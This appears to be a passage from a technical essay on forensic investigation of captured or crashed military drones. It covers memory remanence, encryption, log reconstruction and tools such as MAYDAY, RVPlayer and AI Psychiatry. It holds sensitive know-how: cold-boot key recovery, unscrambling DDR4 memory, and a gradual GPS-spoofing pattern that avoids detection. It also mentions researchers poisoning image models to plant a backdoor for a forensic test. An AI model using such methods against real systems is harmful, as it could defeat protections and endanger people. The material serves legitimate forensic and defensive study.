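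The drone at 90 metres might spend almost a third of its time restarting. The researchers expect the time lost to restarts to be negligible for slow systems, such as heating, and higher for unstable ones, such as aircraft. They tested a prototype on both kinds of system by emulating attacks on the control units of a real helicopter with three degrees of freedom and of a simulated warehouse heating system. They present the tests as a demonstration of feasibility. The tests are only limited evidence that the method would work on a drone in open air, because a free-flying helicopter has six degrees of freedom and the researchers emulated the attacks themselves.

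Restarting does not remove the weakness that let the intruder in. Abdi and colleagues accept that the original software may contain such weaknesses, and calculate each interval as if the intruder will return as soon as the connections are back on. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) cites FIRED, a 2017 proposal that combines frequent resets with software diversification. Diversification changes details of the software between copies or restarts, so that an attack that worked once may not work again.

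### What a restart cannot repair

If the stored software is malicious, for example because someone infiltrated the supply chain, every restart reloads it. The safety controller and the program that sets the timer come from the same storage, so neither can be trusted. Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored copy contains nothing malicious. Proving which software a device has loaded is a separate problem.

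They also assume that the sensors report correctly, and their guarantee excludes GPS jamming and electromagnetic interference with sensors. If false satellite signals make a drone compute that it is five kilometres inside its permitted area when it is actually at the edge, the safe interval will be far too long. A restart can also make navigation worse. If the drone has been tracking its position with inertial sensors since jamming began, clearing its memory may erase that estimate and leave it with no position.

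A reset also won't correct a wrong mission. If the crew entered the wrong coordinates before launch, the drone will reload them and fly there again, even with clean software and accurate sensors. Keeping the mission in read-only memory would stop an intruder from changing it, but the crew couldn't correct it either.

Weapons are the most serious gap in the method. It works because heavy vehicles take time to move, but a drone can release a bomb in a fraction of a second. An intruder with two seconds of control cannot crash the drone at 90 metres, but may be able to drop its bomb. An armed platform would therefore need a separate lock on the weapon that the main computer cannot open by itself.

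Restarting also has the same drawback as "make safe", because it puts the software into a known state by discarding the old one. Traces of the intruder may exist only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Saving one gigabyte of that memory at 100 megabytes per second would take ten seconds, but the drone at 90 metres can safely wait only two.

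## Getting data out of captured or wrecked hardware

A recovery team on the ground has longer to copy a computer's memory than a drone restarting at 90 metres, which has two seconds at most. But most wrecks have lost power before anyone reaches them, and mistakes in the first hour can destroy much of the remaining data. The work is much the same whether the team works for the drone's owner, who wants to find a fault, or for an enemy, who wants its secrets. However, the owner usually starts with the design drawings, the encryption keys and the ground station, while the enemy has only the wreck.

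### From the crash site to the laboratory

Bomb-disposal technicians go first, because a warhead that did not explode in the crash may still explode. The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). If the technicians have to blow up the warhead where it lies, they may be able to remove the electronics beforehand. Damaged lithium batteries can also catch fire hours later.

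The team then photographs the wreck before moving anything, recording the position of each piece, the labels on the circuit boards and which cables are still connected. Without those pictures, nobody can tell later whether a connector came loose in the crash or during transport.

If the computer is still running, the team has to decide whether to keep the power on. Switching it off clears the volatile memory, which may contain a record of what the drone was last tracking. Leaving it on lets the software overwrite old records, and a timer or a radio command might erase everything. With the right equipment, technicians can copy the memory while the computer runs, although the copying program overwrites a little of it. Without that equipment, switching off is usually safer, because the storage holds far more data than the memory. But if the storage is encrypted and currently unlocked, the key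 is in memory, and cutting the power may lock the storage for good. If the computer is already off, the team should leave it off, because starting it writes new entries to its logs and might activate the weapon.

The radios in captured hardware need to be isolated early. *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025) reports that the V2U drone carries a mobile phone modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. A captured V2U with power could therefore connect to the phone network, and its owner might learn where the laboratory is or order the drone to erase its data. A metal-lined box or room blocks the signal, but the modem will keep searching for a network and drain the battery faster, so a computer that has to stay on needs an outside power supply. The SIM card is also useful evidence, because the phone company may have its own record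 of which masts the drone connected to.

Technicians copy the volatile memory first, then the permanent storage. They connect the storage through a device that blocks writing and make a forensic image. Copying a 128-gigabyte drive like the V2U's at 100 megabytes a second takes about 21 minutes. They then calculate a hash, a short number derived from all the data, for both the original and the copy. Changing a single bit would almost certainly change the hash, so matching hashes show that the copy is exact. Solid-state drives make this harder because some of them clear deleted data on their own whenever they have power, even when connected through the blocking device.

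Markings on chips can show who made a part and when. Ukraine has given partner countries hundreds of serial numbers from Russian missiles and drones, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026). Markings can also help establish the earliest date a weapon could have been completed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* reports that markings on a processor from Russia's S-71 missile indicate that the chip left packaging in March 2025, so the missile cannot have been complete before then.

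Everyone who takes charge of a part signs for it and notes the time and the condition of its seal. Together, this custody record and the hashes show whether anyone has changed the data since the team copied them, but not whether the data were genuine when the drone came down.

### Where the records are

Most military drones have several small computers, and each records different things.

| Part | What it may hold | What is often missing |
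| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight controller, which keeps the aircraft stable and steers it | Commands received, flight modes, sensor readings, the stored mission | The last seconds before impact |
| Companion computer, a more powerful one for images or AI | Program code, AI models, maps, lists of recognised objects | Camera frames and intermediate results held only in volatile memory |
| Camera storage | Video, often with times | Everything, if the camera only transmitted its picture |
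| Radio | Network identities, frequencies, keys | Past messages |
| Navigation receiver | The last position, the satellites in use | The raw signals, which would help to reveal spoofing |
| Ground station | Commands sent, reports received, the planned mission | Anything the drone did after the link failed |

The last seconds of a log are often missing because the computer collects entries in volatile memory and writes them to storage in batches. If it writes every five seconds, a drone flying at 40 metres per second can cover up to 200 metres before impact without leaving a permanent record. Writing more often would shorten the gap but wear out the storage sooner.

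The ground station is the easiest part to overlook, because it is undamaged and may be hundreds of kilometres from the crash. Its owner should copy its data as soon as a drone goes missing, because the crew may overwrite the commands they sent to the lost drone if they keep using the station for other flights.

### Ports, debugging connections and chip removal

The least invasive way to read a recovered computer is through its normal ports, such as a USB socket or a memory-card slot. Technicians can read a removable card with just a card reader, but a port works only if the computer starts and its software allows access to the data. A password can block that access, and starting the software may change the records they want.

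Many circuit boards also have debugging connections, small contacts that engineers use during development to read a chip's memory and control its processor. These can work even when the normal software does not start, but the chip still needs power and an intact processor. Manufacturers can permanently disable the connections before selling a product.

If the board is beyond repair, technicians can remove its storage chips and read them in a separate device. This is the best way to get data from a drone that broke apart on impact, but the heat and handling involved in removing a chip can destroy it. Each file may also be stored in pieces across the chip, so the technicians have to reassemble it.

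All three routes can fail after a fire or a long time in the sea. Flash memory, the usual permanent storage in drones, holds data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away faster in heat. A chip may survive a brief fire that ruins the board around it, but a long one can erase its data or crack it. Water does most of its damage by corroding contacts, especially if the water is salty and the power is on. Drying out can make corrosion worse, so accident investigators usually carry flight recorders from the sea to the laboratory in fresh water.

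Technicians should check whether the drone encrypts its storage before they remove anything. If the encryption key is inside the processor, they can't read data from a removed storage chip without the original processor in working order. They may therefore have to repair the board instead of taking it apart, since destroying the processor would also destroy the key.

### How quickly volatile memory fades

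Most computers use DRAM as their main memory. It stores each bit as a charge, or the absence of one, in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the computer has to refresh it, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells hold their contents for much longer than that without refreshing (*Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, 2023), and cooling slows the leakage.

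In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues measured how long PC memory keeps its contents without power. They filled the memory of PCs made between 1999 and 2007 with a known pattern, cut the power, and counted the wrong bits when it came back on. An error rate of 50% means that all the data is lost, because guessing would do as well. At operating temperatures between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, the machine that lost its data fastest reached that point in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in 35 seconds on average.

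The researchers then cooled some of the memory to about −50 °C by spraying it with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster. Typically, fewer than 1% of the bits were wrong after ten minutes without power. In one machine, 41% were wrong after a minute at operating temperature, but none after a minute at −50 °C. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, only 0.17% of the bits in one module had changed.

Newer memory usually loses its data faster without power. In 2017, Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues tested five DDR3 memory modules and two from the next generation, DDR4 (*Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*). At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within three seconds. At about −25 °C, they kept 90 to 99% of their data while being moved to another machine, which took around five seconds.

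In *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), the firmware company 3mdeb tested 12 DDR4 and DDR5 modules at about 18 to 19 °C and concluded that most would hold too little data to be useful after about three seconds without power. The desktop DDR5 modules lost everything immediately. But one four-gigabyte DDR4 module had only 6% of its bits wrong after 20 seconds and took two minutes to fade completely, while an eight-gigabyte module from the same product line lost nearly everything immediately. The company ran each test only once and did not control the room temperature, so the exact times are uncertain. The gap between those two modules is too large to be explained by these limitations, so investigators cannot predict a module's fading time from its brand.

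How much fading matters depends on the data. 3mdeb found that with 10% of the bits wrong, a sentence was unintelligible but a picture was still recognisable. An uncompressed camera frame might therefore survive in memory after the drone's text messages had become unreadable. Encryption keys can also survive, because software often stores a longer table of numbers calculated from the key, and errors can be corrected by checking these numbers against one another. Using this method, Halderman and colleagues could recover nearly any 128-bit key of the common AES type within seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed.

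Modern processors also scramble data before writing it to memory, by combining it with a sequence of apparently random bits. Manufacturers introduced this to reduce electrical noise, and it protects data only weakly. Memory usually contains many blocks of zeros, and scrambling a block of zeros produces the sequence itself. Yitbarek and colleagues found a test that recognises such blocks, and used them to recover encryption keys from scrambled DDR4 memory. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) had already unscrambled DDR3 for forensic use with at most 128 bytes of known data.

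These methods will rarely help with a crashed drone. Unless the team reaches it within seconds of the power failing, the main memory will be empty, and an ordinary winter night is not nearly cold enough to prevent this. A battery in the wreck does not preserve the data once the computer has shut down. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) explains that a laptop refreshes its memory only while it is running or suspended. The compact computers in drones also tend to have soldered memory. Removing it is possible, but the heat makes the data fade faster.

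Technicians have the best chance of recovering data from memory when a platform stops without losing power, like the US Navy drone boats that sat idling in the sea. They can cool the memory before cutting the power, or copy it while the computer runs. Restarting the boat's own computer afterwards is risky, because machines with error-correcting memory, which is common in servers, usually overwrite all of that memory at start-up.

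Processors also contain a small amount of faster memory, called SRAM, which cooling does not preserve in the same way. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that preserves the contents of SRAM by using the separate power supplies inside a chip. The attack requires a chip with a suitable design and access to the board.

### What the V2U's parts show

The V2U drone first appeared in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published its examination of the drone on 9 June 2025 and said the V2U's distinguishing feature was that it could search for and select targets on its own using AI. But most of the published evidence was a list of parts, which alone supports a narrower conclusion than the agency's.

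| Found in the V2U | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to AI | Recognising objects in flight | Which AI model it ran, if any, and whether a person confirmed the target |
| Camera with a Sony sensor | Pictures for a person or a program | Who or what used them |
| 128-gigabyte solid-state drive | Storing pictures of the ground for navigation | What was on it |
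| Laser rangefinder pointing down | Measuring height, perhaps matching the shape of the terrain | Whether the software did any matching |
| One satellite navigation module | Finding its position when nobody is jamming it | How far the drone relied on it |
| Mobile phone modem | Remote flying with live video | Whether a person was flying it in a given attack |

Defence Intelligence was more careful about navigation than about targeting. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the agency's statement said that the drone "presumably" compares camera pictures with stored ones, and that having only one satellite module "probably" means the Russians have given up on satellite navigation because of jamming. The second inference is weak, since one module is enough to use satellite navigation whenever the signal is good. The published parts give no more reason to be sure about targeting than about navigation,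 because the same camera and computer could do either. The agency may have had better evidence that it did not publish, such as files from the drive. Calibre Defence concludes only that the V2U could identify and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models were trained effectively.

The modem is the main reason to be careful about saying who or what chose the target in any particular attack. It lets a person fly the drone by video, so the presence of an AI computer cannot show whether the person or the computer made the choice.

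Some of the other claims rest on how the drones behaved. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them circled over Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 before attacking vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. He said that the different colours painted on their wings helped them recognise each other and keep formation. This is possible, but the paint could also help a launch crew or remote pilots tell them apart. Long War Journal suggests that, if the drones did choose those targets, their AI may have mistaken civilians for soldiers or its programmers may have counted civilian vehicles as targets. Investigators cannot distinguish between these explanations from the paint and circuit boards alone, though the program and its model could help them do so.

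Even identifying a part can go wrong. Interfax-Ukraine and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* both report that Defence Intelligence identified the drone's Chinese computer as a Leetop A203, while Long War Journal calls the board an A603. The difference hardly affects what the drone could do, but it matters to anyone trying to trace the seller.

### The AI-equipped Shaheds

The Shahed-136 is a much larger Iranian-designed attack drone, which Russia calls the Geran-2. Two weeks after the V2U report, Defence Intelligence gave UNITED24 Media its analysis of a version marked MS001. The MS001 also contained a Jetson. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* describes the Jetson as "believed to enable" target recognition and guidance in the last part of the flight. The analysis lists 97 foreign components, 65 of them American. It did not confirm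 that the drone could use AI to change its route or dodge air defences.

A Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, went much further in a LinkedIn post. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes him as calling the MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target and strikes without outside commands. He may have had access to evidence from attacks, but the parts he lists do not establish that the drone chooses and strikes targets on its own. They include a radio modem, which could carry an operator's commands as well as messages between drones.

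The MS001's video encoder is just as ambiguous. It turns the camera's analogue signal into high-definition digital video, which could go to the Jetson, to a person on the ground, or to both. The four-element antenna is more informative. It resists jamming, and the designers probably would not have added it unless they expected to use satellite navigation. The MS001 seems to differ from the V2U in this respect, if Defence Intelligence has interpreted the V2U's single module correctly.

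General-purpose computers are also not unusual in this family of drones. UNITED24 Media reports that Geran drones have contained Raspberry Pi computers, small boards popular with hobbyists, since about 2023. A Jetson is much better suited to AI than a Raspberry Pi, so it is stronger evidence of an AI function. But a Jetson can also do ordinary video processing, and according to UNN, Defence Intelligence described the MS-series computer in a later summary as specialised for both AI and video processing.

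The agency's database entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the module as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit and includes a photograph, but does not describe what the module did. Some press reports call it an Orin NX, a faster model. The entry is the better source for the part because it comes from the people who examined the drone.

Similarly, in 2026 Defence Intelligence identified 35 electronic components in the S-71 missile but said only that the Jetson "may indicate" the use of AI, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). To learn more, investigators have to read the storage. They could do this with the computers from the 2026 Zaporizhzhia attack, which had no encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

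### Encryption, anti-tamper circuits and erasure

Good encryption would have kept those files from the investigators. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Investigators therefore look for the key or for a mistake in how the designers used it.

Designers can keep disk encryption keys out of main memory. *Security Through Amnesia* (2011) presents Loop-Amnesia, a system that holds the keys only in registers, tiny stores inside the processor, so a copy of main memory does not contain them. Other data in memory stays exposed, which is why some processors encrypt everything in memory. Another defence is to erase the memory. *Dataplant* (2019) describes an industry scheme that clears it when the computer switches off, or at the next start if the computer did not switch off cleanly. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory chips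 that delete their own contents whenever power returns, which would also stop someone from reading the data by moving the chips to another machine.

Anti-tamper circuits protect an encryption key from someone who opens the case. One common design surrounds the chip with a mesh of fine wires and keeps the key in memory powered by a small battery. If a wire breaks or the battery fails, the key is lost. A system can also delete the key on command. Deleting a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second and makes the whole encrypted drive unreadable, whereas overwriting a 128-gigabyte drive at 100 megabytes a second takes about 21 minutes, which is too long for a falling drone.

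A crash can break the mesh just as tampering can, and the battery can run down while the wreck lies on the seabed. In either case, the owner's investigators can't read the drive any more than an enemy could. A drone can also erase its data by mistake, as the Global Hawk did when it responded to another aircraft's termination order. If the flight log is on the same encrypted drive as the secret maps, one command destroys both.

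The simplest precaution is to keep a copy of the storage key at base. If the drone erases its own copy, the owner can still read the drive after recovering it, but an enemy cannot. Each aircraft needs its own key, or a single theft would expose the whole fleet.

Designers can also encrypt the log separately, so that the drone can write it but not read it back. Before launch, the crew load a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, and keep the matching private key at base. For each minute of flight, the drone generates a temporary key and encrypts that minute's log with it. It then encrypts the temporary key with the public key, saves the result and deletes the unencrypted copy. An enemy who captures the drone may be able to read the minute in progress, but not the earlier ones. The drone can erase its maps, AI models and radio keys but keep the log, which investigators at base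 can still open with the private key.

This design adds complexity, and the log is still lost if fire destroys the storage chip. It also doesn't help an owner whose drone comes down in enemy territory, unless the drone sent the owner copies of its log before the link failed.

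## Reconstructing what the system did and why

A recovered log is mostly columns of timestamped numbers. To reconstruct a flight from several logs, investigators put the events in order, compare what the operators commanded with what the platform did, and list possible causes of any mismatch. They then test each cause, often by repeating the mission in a simulator.

### Putting events in order

Each computer timestamps its log entries with its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree. Suppose the ground station's log shows a command leaving at 14:00:10.0, and the drone's log shows it arriving at 14:00:12.3. If the radio transmission takes a tenth of a second, the drone's clock is 2.2 seconds ahead, and investigators subtract that from all the drone's timestamps. They also need a matching pair of entries from late in the flight, because clocks drift. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million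 gains 72 milliseconds an hour, or more than a second in a 20-hour flight.

Even with perfect clocks, investigators can't order events that the computer recorded too rarely. Suppose a drone records its flight mode ten times a second, but records only once a second whether its radio is receiving. The radio entry reads "receiving" at 14:05:07 and "nothing" at 14:05:08. The mode changes to "return to base" between 14:05:07.3 and 14:05:07.4. The link may have failed first and caused the mode change. Or something else may have made the drone turn for home, and the turn broke the link by pointing the drone's antenna away from the ground station.

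Other facts may establish the order of events. If the software waits ten seconds without a signal before it turns for home, an interruption that began less than a second before the turn cannot have caused it. The ground station may also have logged when each report from the drone arrived. If reports came ten times a second, this would narrow the time of the failure to a tenth of a second. Until they find such evidence, investigators should give each event a range of possible times and claim an order only where the ranges don't overlap.

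With the logs aligned, they can follow each command from the ground station to its effect.

| Ground station's log | Drone's log | Effect on the flight | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent | No entry | None | The radio link, or gaps in the drone's log |
| Sent | Received and rejected | None | Flight mode, keys, validity checks |
| Sent | Accepted | None or wrong | Control software, motors, control surfaces |
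| Sent | Accepted | As commanded | The operator's order |
| No entry | Accepted | As commanded | Another station, an intruder, gaps in the ground log |

Several possible causes usually remain. In 2009 Serguei Mokhov, a computer scientist at Concordia University in Montreal, proposed a formal language for checking them by computer. His paper *Towards Improving Validation, Verification, Crash Investigations, and Event Reconstruction of Flight-Critical Systems* describes each observation by a property, a minimum and maximum duration, a credibility weight and, if available, a time. Engineers write each theory as a sequence of events, and a program checks whether it agrees with the observations from all the sensors. The program works backwards from the evidence by reversing a transition function like the tables in the section on unknown machines.

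When more than one theory fits, Mokhov usually prefers the one that involves more events and observations or has more credible evidence behind it. The preference for longer theories is doubtful, because anyone can lengthen a theory by adding events that nobody can check. Investigators would do better to look for a record that fits some of the theories but not others, such as the arrival times in the example above. Mokhov's paper is a draft proposal, and he left tests on large realistic cases for later.

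### From the flight log to the program

After an accident, a drone's log may show that the drone became unstable without showing which part of its software was at fault. In *From Control Model to Program*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe MAYDAY, a tool that traces such an accident back to the program code. They built it for ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that many commercial drones use.

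An autopilot of this kind is a chain of simple controllers. One compares the drone's position with its target position and sets a target velocity. The next compares the actual velocity with that target and sets a target acceleration, and so on down to the motors. If the velocity strays from its target while the acceleration still matches its target, the velocity controller is probably setting the wrong target acceleration.

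Before the flight, MAYDAY maps these quantities onto the source code and adds recording instructions to the parts that handle them. Those parts make up about 40% of the program's basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions without branches. After an accident, MAYDAY finds the first controller that went wrong and works out which inputs could have caused the error. It then traces the recorded execution back to the command, setting or sensor reading that started the problem.

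In one test, a simulated drone picked up a package, and its operator raised a setting called the gain to maintain its speed despite the extra weight. The drone flew normally in a straight line, but became unstable and crashed when it made a planned 90-degree turn. The operator changed the gain in cycle 13,938 of the control program, the turn began in cycle 20,858, and the velocity strayed from its target around cycle 23,267. If the program ran 400 cycles a second, as on the researchers' real drone, the cause came about 23 seconds before the first symptom.

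The delay occurred because the controller multiplies the velocity error by the gain to get the acceleration it commands, so a higher gain has little effect while the error is small. If the error in steady flight is 0.02 metres per second, raising the gain from 0.6 to 5.7 raises the commanded acceleration from 0.01 to 0.11 metres per second squared, which nobody would notice. At the turn, the drone's eastward velocity has to go from zero to 5 metres per second, so the error is 5 metres per second. The same change in gain then raises the commanded acceleration from 3 to 28.5 metres per second squared, nearly three times the acceleration of gravity. MAYDAY narrowed the search to 89 lines of code, where the researchers found that the program accepted any gain without checking that it was reasonable.

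Another test reproduced a fault that made a drone reject its operator's commands. The drone was flying at 2 metres per second when the operator slowed it to 15 centimetres per second to film the ground. It then ignored every order to speed up. The program was supposed to refuse speeds below 20 centimetres per second, but a programmer had used the wrong variable, so it checked the current speed setting instead of the new one. The check therefore allowed the order to slow down, because the setting was still 2 metres per second, and blocked every later order because the setting was now 15 centimetres per second. The drone stayed stable throughout and its velocity always matched its target, so only a comparison with the operator's commands revealed the fault. MAYDAY narrowed the search for the error to 44 lines of code.

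Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs, using a simulator for safety. In every case, the bug was in the code MAYDAY identified, which ranged from 22 to 137 lines. A simpler method without MAYDAY's recordings left more than 4,000 basic blocks to search each time, while MAYDAY left 50 or fewer.

On a real quadrotor, the added recording lengthened the program's tasks by an average of 3.32% of the time allowed for them, and no task missed its deadline. It produced up to 1.3 gigabytes of data in a 30-minute flight, at about 48 times the rate of the ordinary log. That much data fits on a memory card but is far too much for most radio links.

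The researchers chose accidents that they already knew came from the kind of bug MAYDAY looks for, so its ten out of ten result doesn't show how often it would explain an unexplained crash. MAYDAY doesn't cover broken parts or spoofed sensors, and it assumes that the logs survive intact. Finding a bug also doesn't guarantee that it will be completely fixed. ArduPilot's developers had fixed four of the ten bugs only in the checks before take-off, so an operator could still enter a dangerous value in flight. The developers said that checking every setting might make the software too large for some of the small computers it runs on.

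### Changing one thing and flying again

Investigators also want to know whether the accident would have happened without the suspected cause. Feeding the recorded sensor readings back through the software can reproduce its decisions but cannot answer this question, because with a different setting the drone would have flown differently and its sensors would have recorded different readings.

*RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) presents a tool that separates a vehicle's own motion from outside disturbances. A mathematical model on board predicts how the vehicle should move, and any difference between the prediction and the actual motion comes mainly from disturbances such as wind and rough ground. RVPlayer records more detail when the difference is large. Investigators can later remove a command, restore a setting or change the code, and simulate the vehicle under the same disturbances.

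In their main example, an attacker raises a delivery drone's gain from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies for days without trouble because its routes are straight or turn gently. Then it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust and crashes. When the researchers replayed the flight without the wind, the drone did not crash. It would also have made the turn in the wind if the gain had still been 0.6.

Choi and colleagues count a factor as a root cause if removing it prevents the accident. By that definition, the gust was a root cause too. The replay can show that the crash would not have happened without both the gust and the gain of 5.7, but which one to call the cause depends on the investigation's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent another crash, it makes sense to focus on the gain, because the owner can stop the drone from accepting that value but cannot prevent gusts.

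The most useful test of the method compared such replays with real flights. The researchers flew a drone around a square and changed three settings during the flight. They flew the route again the same day with different combinations of those changes left out, five times for each combination. RVPlayer simulated the same combinations from the record of the first flight, and the simulated paths stayed close to the real ones. However, these were ordinary flights, and the simulator may be less accurate for a tumbling drone.

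RVPlayer also looks for spoofed sensors. It starts from the vehicle's final position, which investigators can see. If the satellite receiver recorded a different final position, its readings were false. If the positions agree, RVPlayer uses the receiver to check the inertial sensors, then uses both to check the barometer and compass.

Investigators can work out when the spoofing began by comparing the satellite position with the one computed from the inertial sensors. Suppose an attacker starts moving the satellite position at time *t*₀ by *c* metres per second. From then on, the difference between the two positions is *e*(*t*) = *c*(*t* − *t*₀) − *D*(*t*), where *D*(*t*) is the drift of the inertial sensors. The start is hard to see in a graph of *e*(*t*) because the drift is growing as well. The second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, contains only the sensors' small acceleration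 error, except for a spike at *t*₀ with a height of about *c* times the number of readings per second. If *c* is 0.5 metres per second and there are ten readings a second, the spike is 5 metres per second squared, while the inertial error might be 0.01.

An attacker who knows this could start more gently. A false shift accelerating at 0.005 metres per second squared would produce no such spike but would still reach 900 metres after ten minutes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to tell when an attack began if its errors stay very small. In their tests on drones and ground rovers, the estimated start was usually about a second off.

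The RVPlayer paper reports that, in tests on 1,194 attacks, the tool identified the causes without false alarms. That number overstates the variety of the tests, because 1,146 of the attacks were variations on one type of satellite spoofing, applied to recordings of five car drives. The other 48 covered drones and rovers, both real and simulated. In twelve attacks on settings, RVPlayer had to find the one or two harmful changes among ten. Trying every combination would take 1,024 replays, but RVPlayer needed between 112 and 178, which took from half an hour to well over two hours.

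RVPlayer cut the volume of the vehicles' ordinary detailed logs by more than 90% and added less than 8% to the program's running time. In the same tests, MAYDAY needed 40.5 times as much storage as RVPlayer and led to the right code in only six of the twelve attacks on settings. MAYDAY tends to work poorly when an outside disturbance disrupts every controller almost at once. In the delivery example, all of them looked abnormal within a tenth of a second. The comparison comes from RVPlayer's developers, although one of them, Xiangyu Zhang, had also worked on MAYDAY. The tools also do different jobs, since only MAYDAY traces the program's execution to a small set of lines of code.

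Later work has moved towards vehicles that rely more on AI. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) noted that both tools mainly address drones, and studied accidents involving self-driving cars instead. Other researchers have focused on recovering the AI model.

### Recovering the model, its inputs and its reasons

Most drones carry a fixed AI model, so investigators can use the copy at base. But if a model keeps learning after deployment, the only current version may be in the system's memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that extracts such a model from copies of a computer's main memory and its graphics processor's memory.

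AI Psychiatry needs copies of both main memory and the graphics processor's memory. The graphics processor usually holds the weights as long runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer of the network ends and the next begins. Main memory holds the description of the layers, including their sizes. The tool searches main memory for the object that represents the whole model, follows its links to each layer, and uses the sizes to find the matching weights. It then rebuilds the network on another computer so that investigators can run it.

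Oygenblik and colleagues tested the tool on 30 models that classified small photographs, traffic signs or film reviews. The models had up to 94 million weights and were built in several versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most common frameworks for AI programs. The tool recovered all 30 without error and ran them again.

They also simulated an investigation of a self-driving car that had misread a sign. They planted a backdoor in some of the models by adding doctored pictures to the training data, so that a particular mark on a sign could make the model misread it. Inspecting the recovered models' weights revealed the backdoor in every poisoned model, but also produced four false alarms. Testing the models only by feeding them pictures and checking their answers found none of the backdoors and took about two days per model. Recovering a model took up to six hours, and inspecting its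 weights took about another hour and a half.

Finding a backdoor in the model does not prove that the backdoor caused the crash. In one of the poisoned models, the mark triggered the backdoor in only 1.3% of the pictures it appeared in. Investigators also need to know what the camera captured. In the researchers' example, that evidence came from outside the memory copy: an investigator went back to the road, photographed the signs and found one with a matching mark. The model may not give the same answer for a photograph taken later, from another angle and in different light, as it did for the original camera frame.

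Suppose the armed drone from the first section has attacked a tractor. If investigators have only the model, they can test it on a thousand pictures of tractors and count how many it misclassifies as military trucks. If they have only the camera frame, they can see that the tractor was in view but not how the software classified it. If they have both, they can run the frame through the model and see the label, provided they also know anything the model had stored from earlier frames.

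They would still not know why the model chose that label. To investigate, they could cover parts of the picture and run the model again. If covering a pipe on the trailer changes "military truck" to "tractor", the pipe affected the label. That helps an engineer who has to retrain the model, but it doesn't show what the network had learned about pipes, or whether the drone would still have fired if the pipe hadn't been there.

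The memory copy is hard to get in practice because main memory usually loses its contents within seconds of the power going off. AI Psychiatry therefore suits a car that stops with its computer still running much better than a drone that crashes. It also assumes that the model runs in an ordinary framework that nobody has disguised. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, 2026) presents another tool, for models that combine open-source parts with a company's own code.

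*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) deals with drones that learn in flight and then crash where investigators can't reach them. The FIRA system collects data from the drone's neural network during the mission and sends them back, so that investigators can rebuild the model without the wreck. Oygenblik's *FIRA Accepted to USENIX 2026* (2025) explains that such drones often have very little bandwidth for sending data. A model with 94 million weights of four bytes each is 376 megabytes, and sending it once at one megabit per second would take 50 minutes.

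FIRA aims to learn whether the model caused the crash, so having the model is only part of its method. The *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) lists a map of causes and effects in the autopilot's software and a technique called layer conductance, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output. Together these could connect a change in the model to a change in how the drone flew. But an attacker who jams the link while poisoning the model would leave a gap in the data at the most important moment.

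### Why a replay may not match the flight

Missing data are an obvious reason. Choi and colleagues found that a real drone with two detailed logging options switched on lost 85.6% of its log entries, because its processor was too slow to write them. Wind data are usually missing too, because few drones measure wind. When RVPlayer's simulation included disturbances such as wind, its positions were off by less than 0.73 metres on average. Without them, the average error was more than four times as large.

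Timing can also differ. A control program has to finish each cycle by a deadline, and it skips less urgent tasks when it runs late. A faster laboratory computer may skip none of them, so it may act on a sensor reading one cycle earlier than the drone did.

Some programs use random numbers, for instance to test many guesses about the drone's position. A computer produces these numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the log contains the seed, the replay can generate the same numbers, but each part of the program will get the ones it used in flight only if all the parts draw them in the same order as before.

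A less obvious problem is that parallel arithmetic can give different results from the same inputs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds many numbers at once, and the order may vary from run to run. The differences are usually tiny, but if a drone attacks only when its model's confidence score is at least 90%, a tiny difference can raise the score from 89.99999% to 90%.

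Investigators may also have the wrong software version. Even a deliberate change, such as a corrected check, can make the program take a different path during replay and request data the drone never recorded. Choi and colleagues give this as a reason earlier replay tools could not simply test changes.

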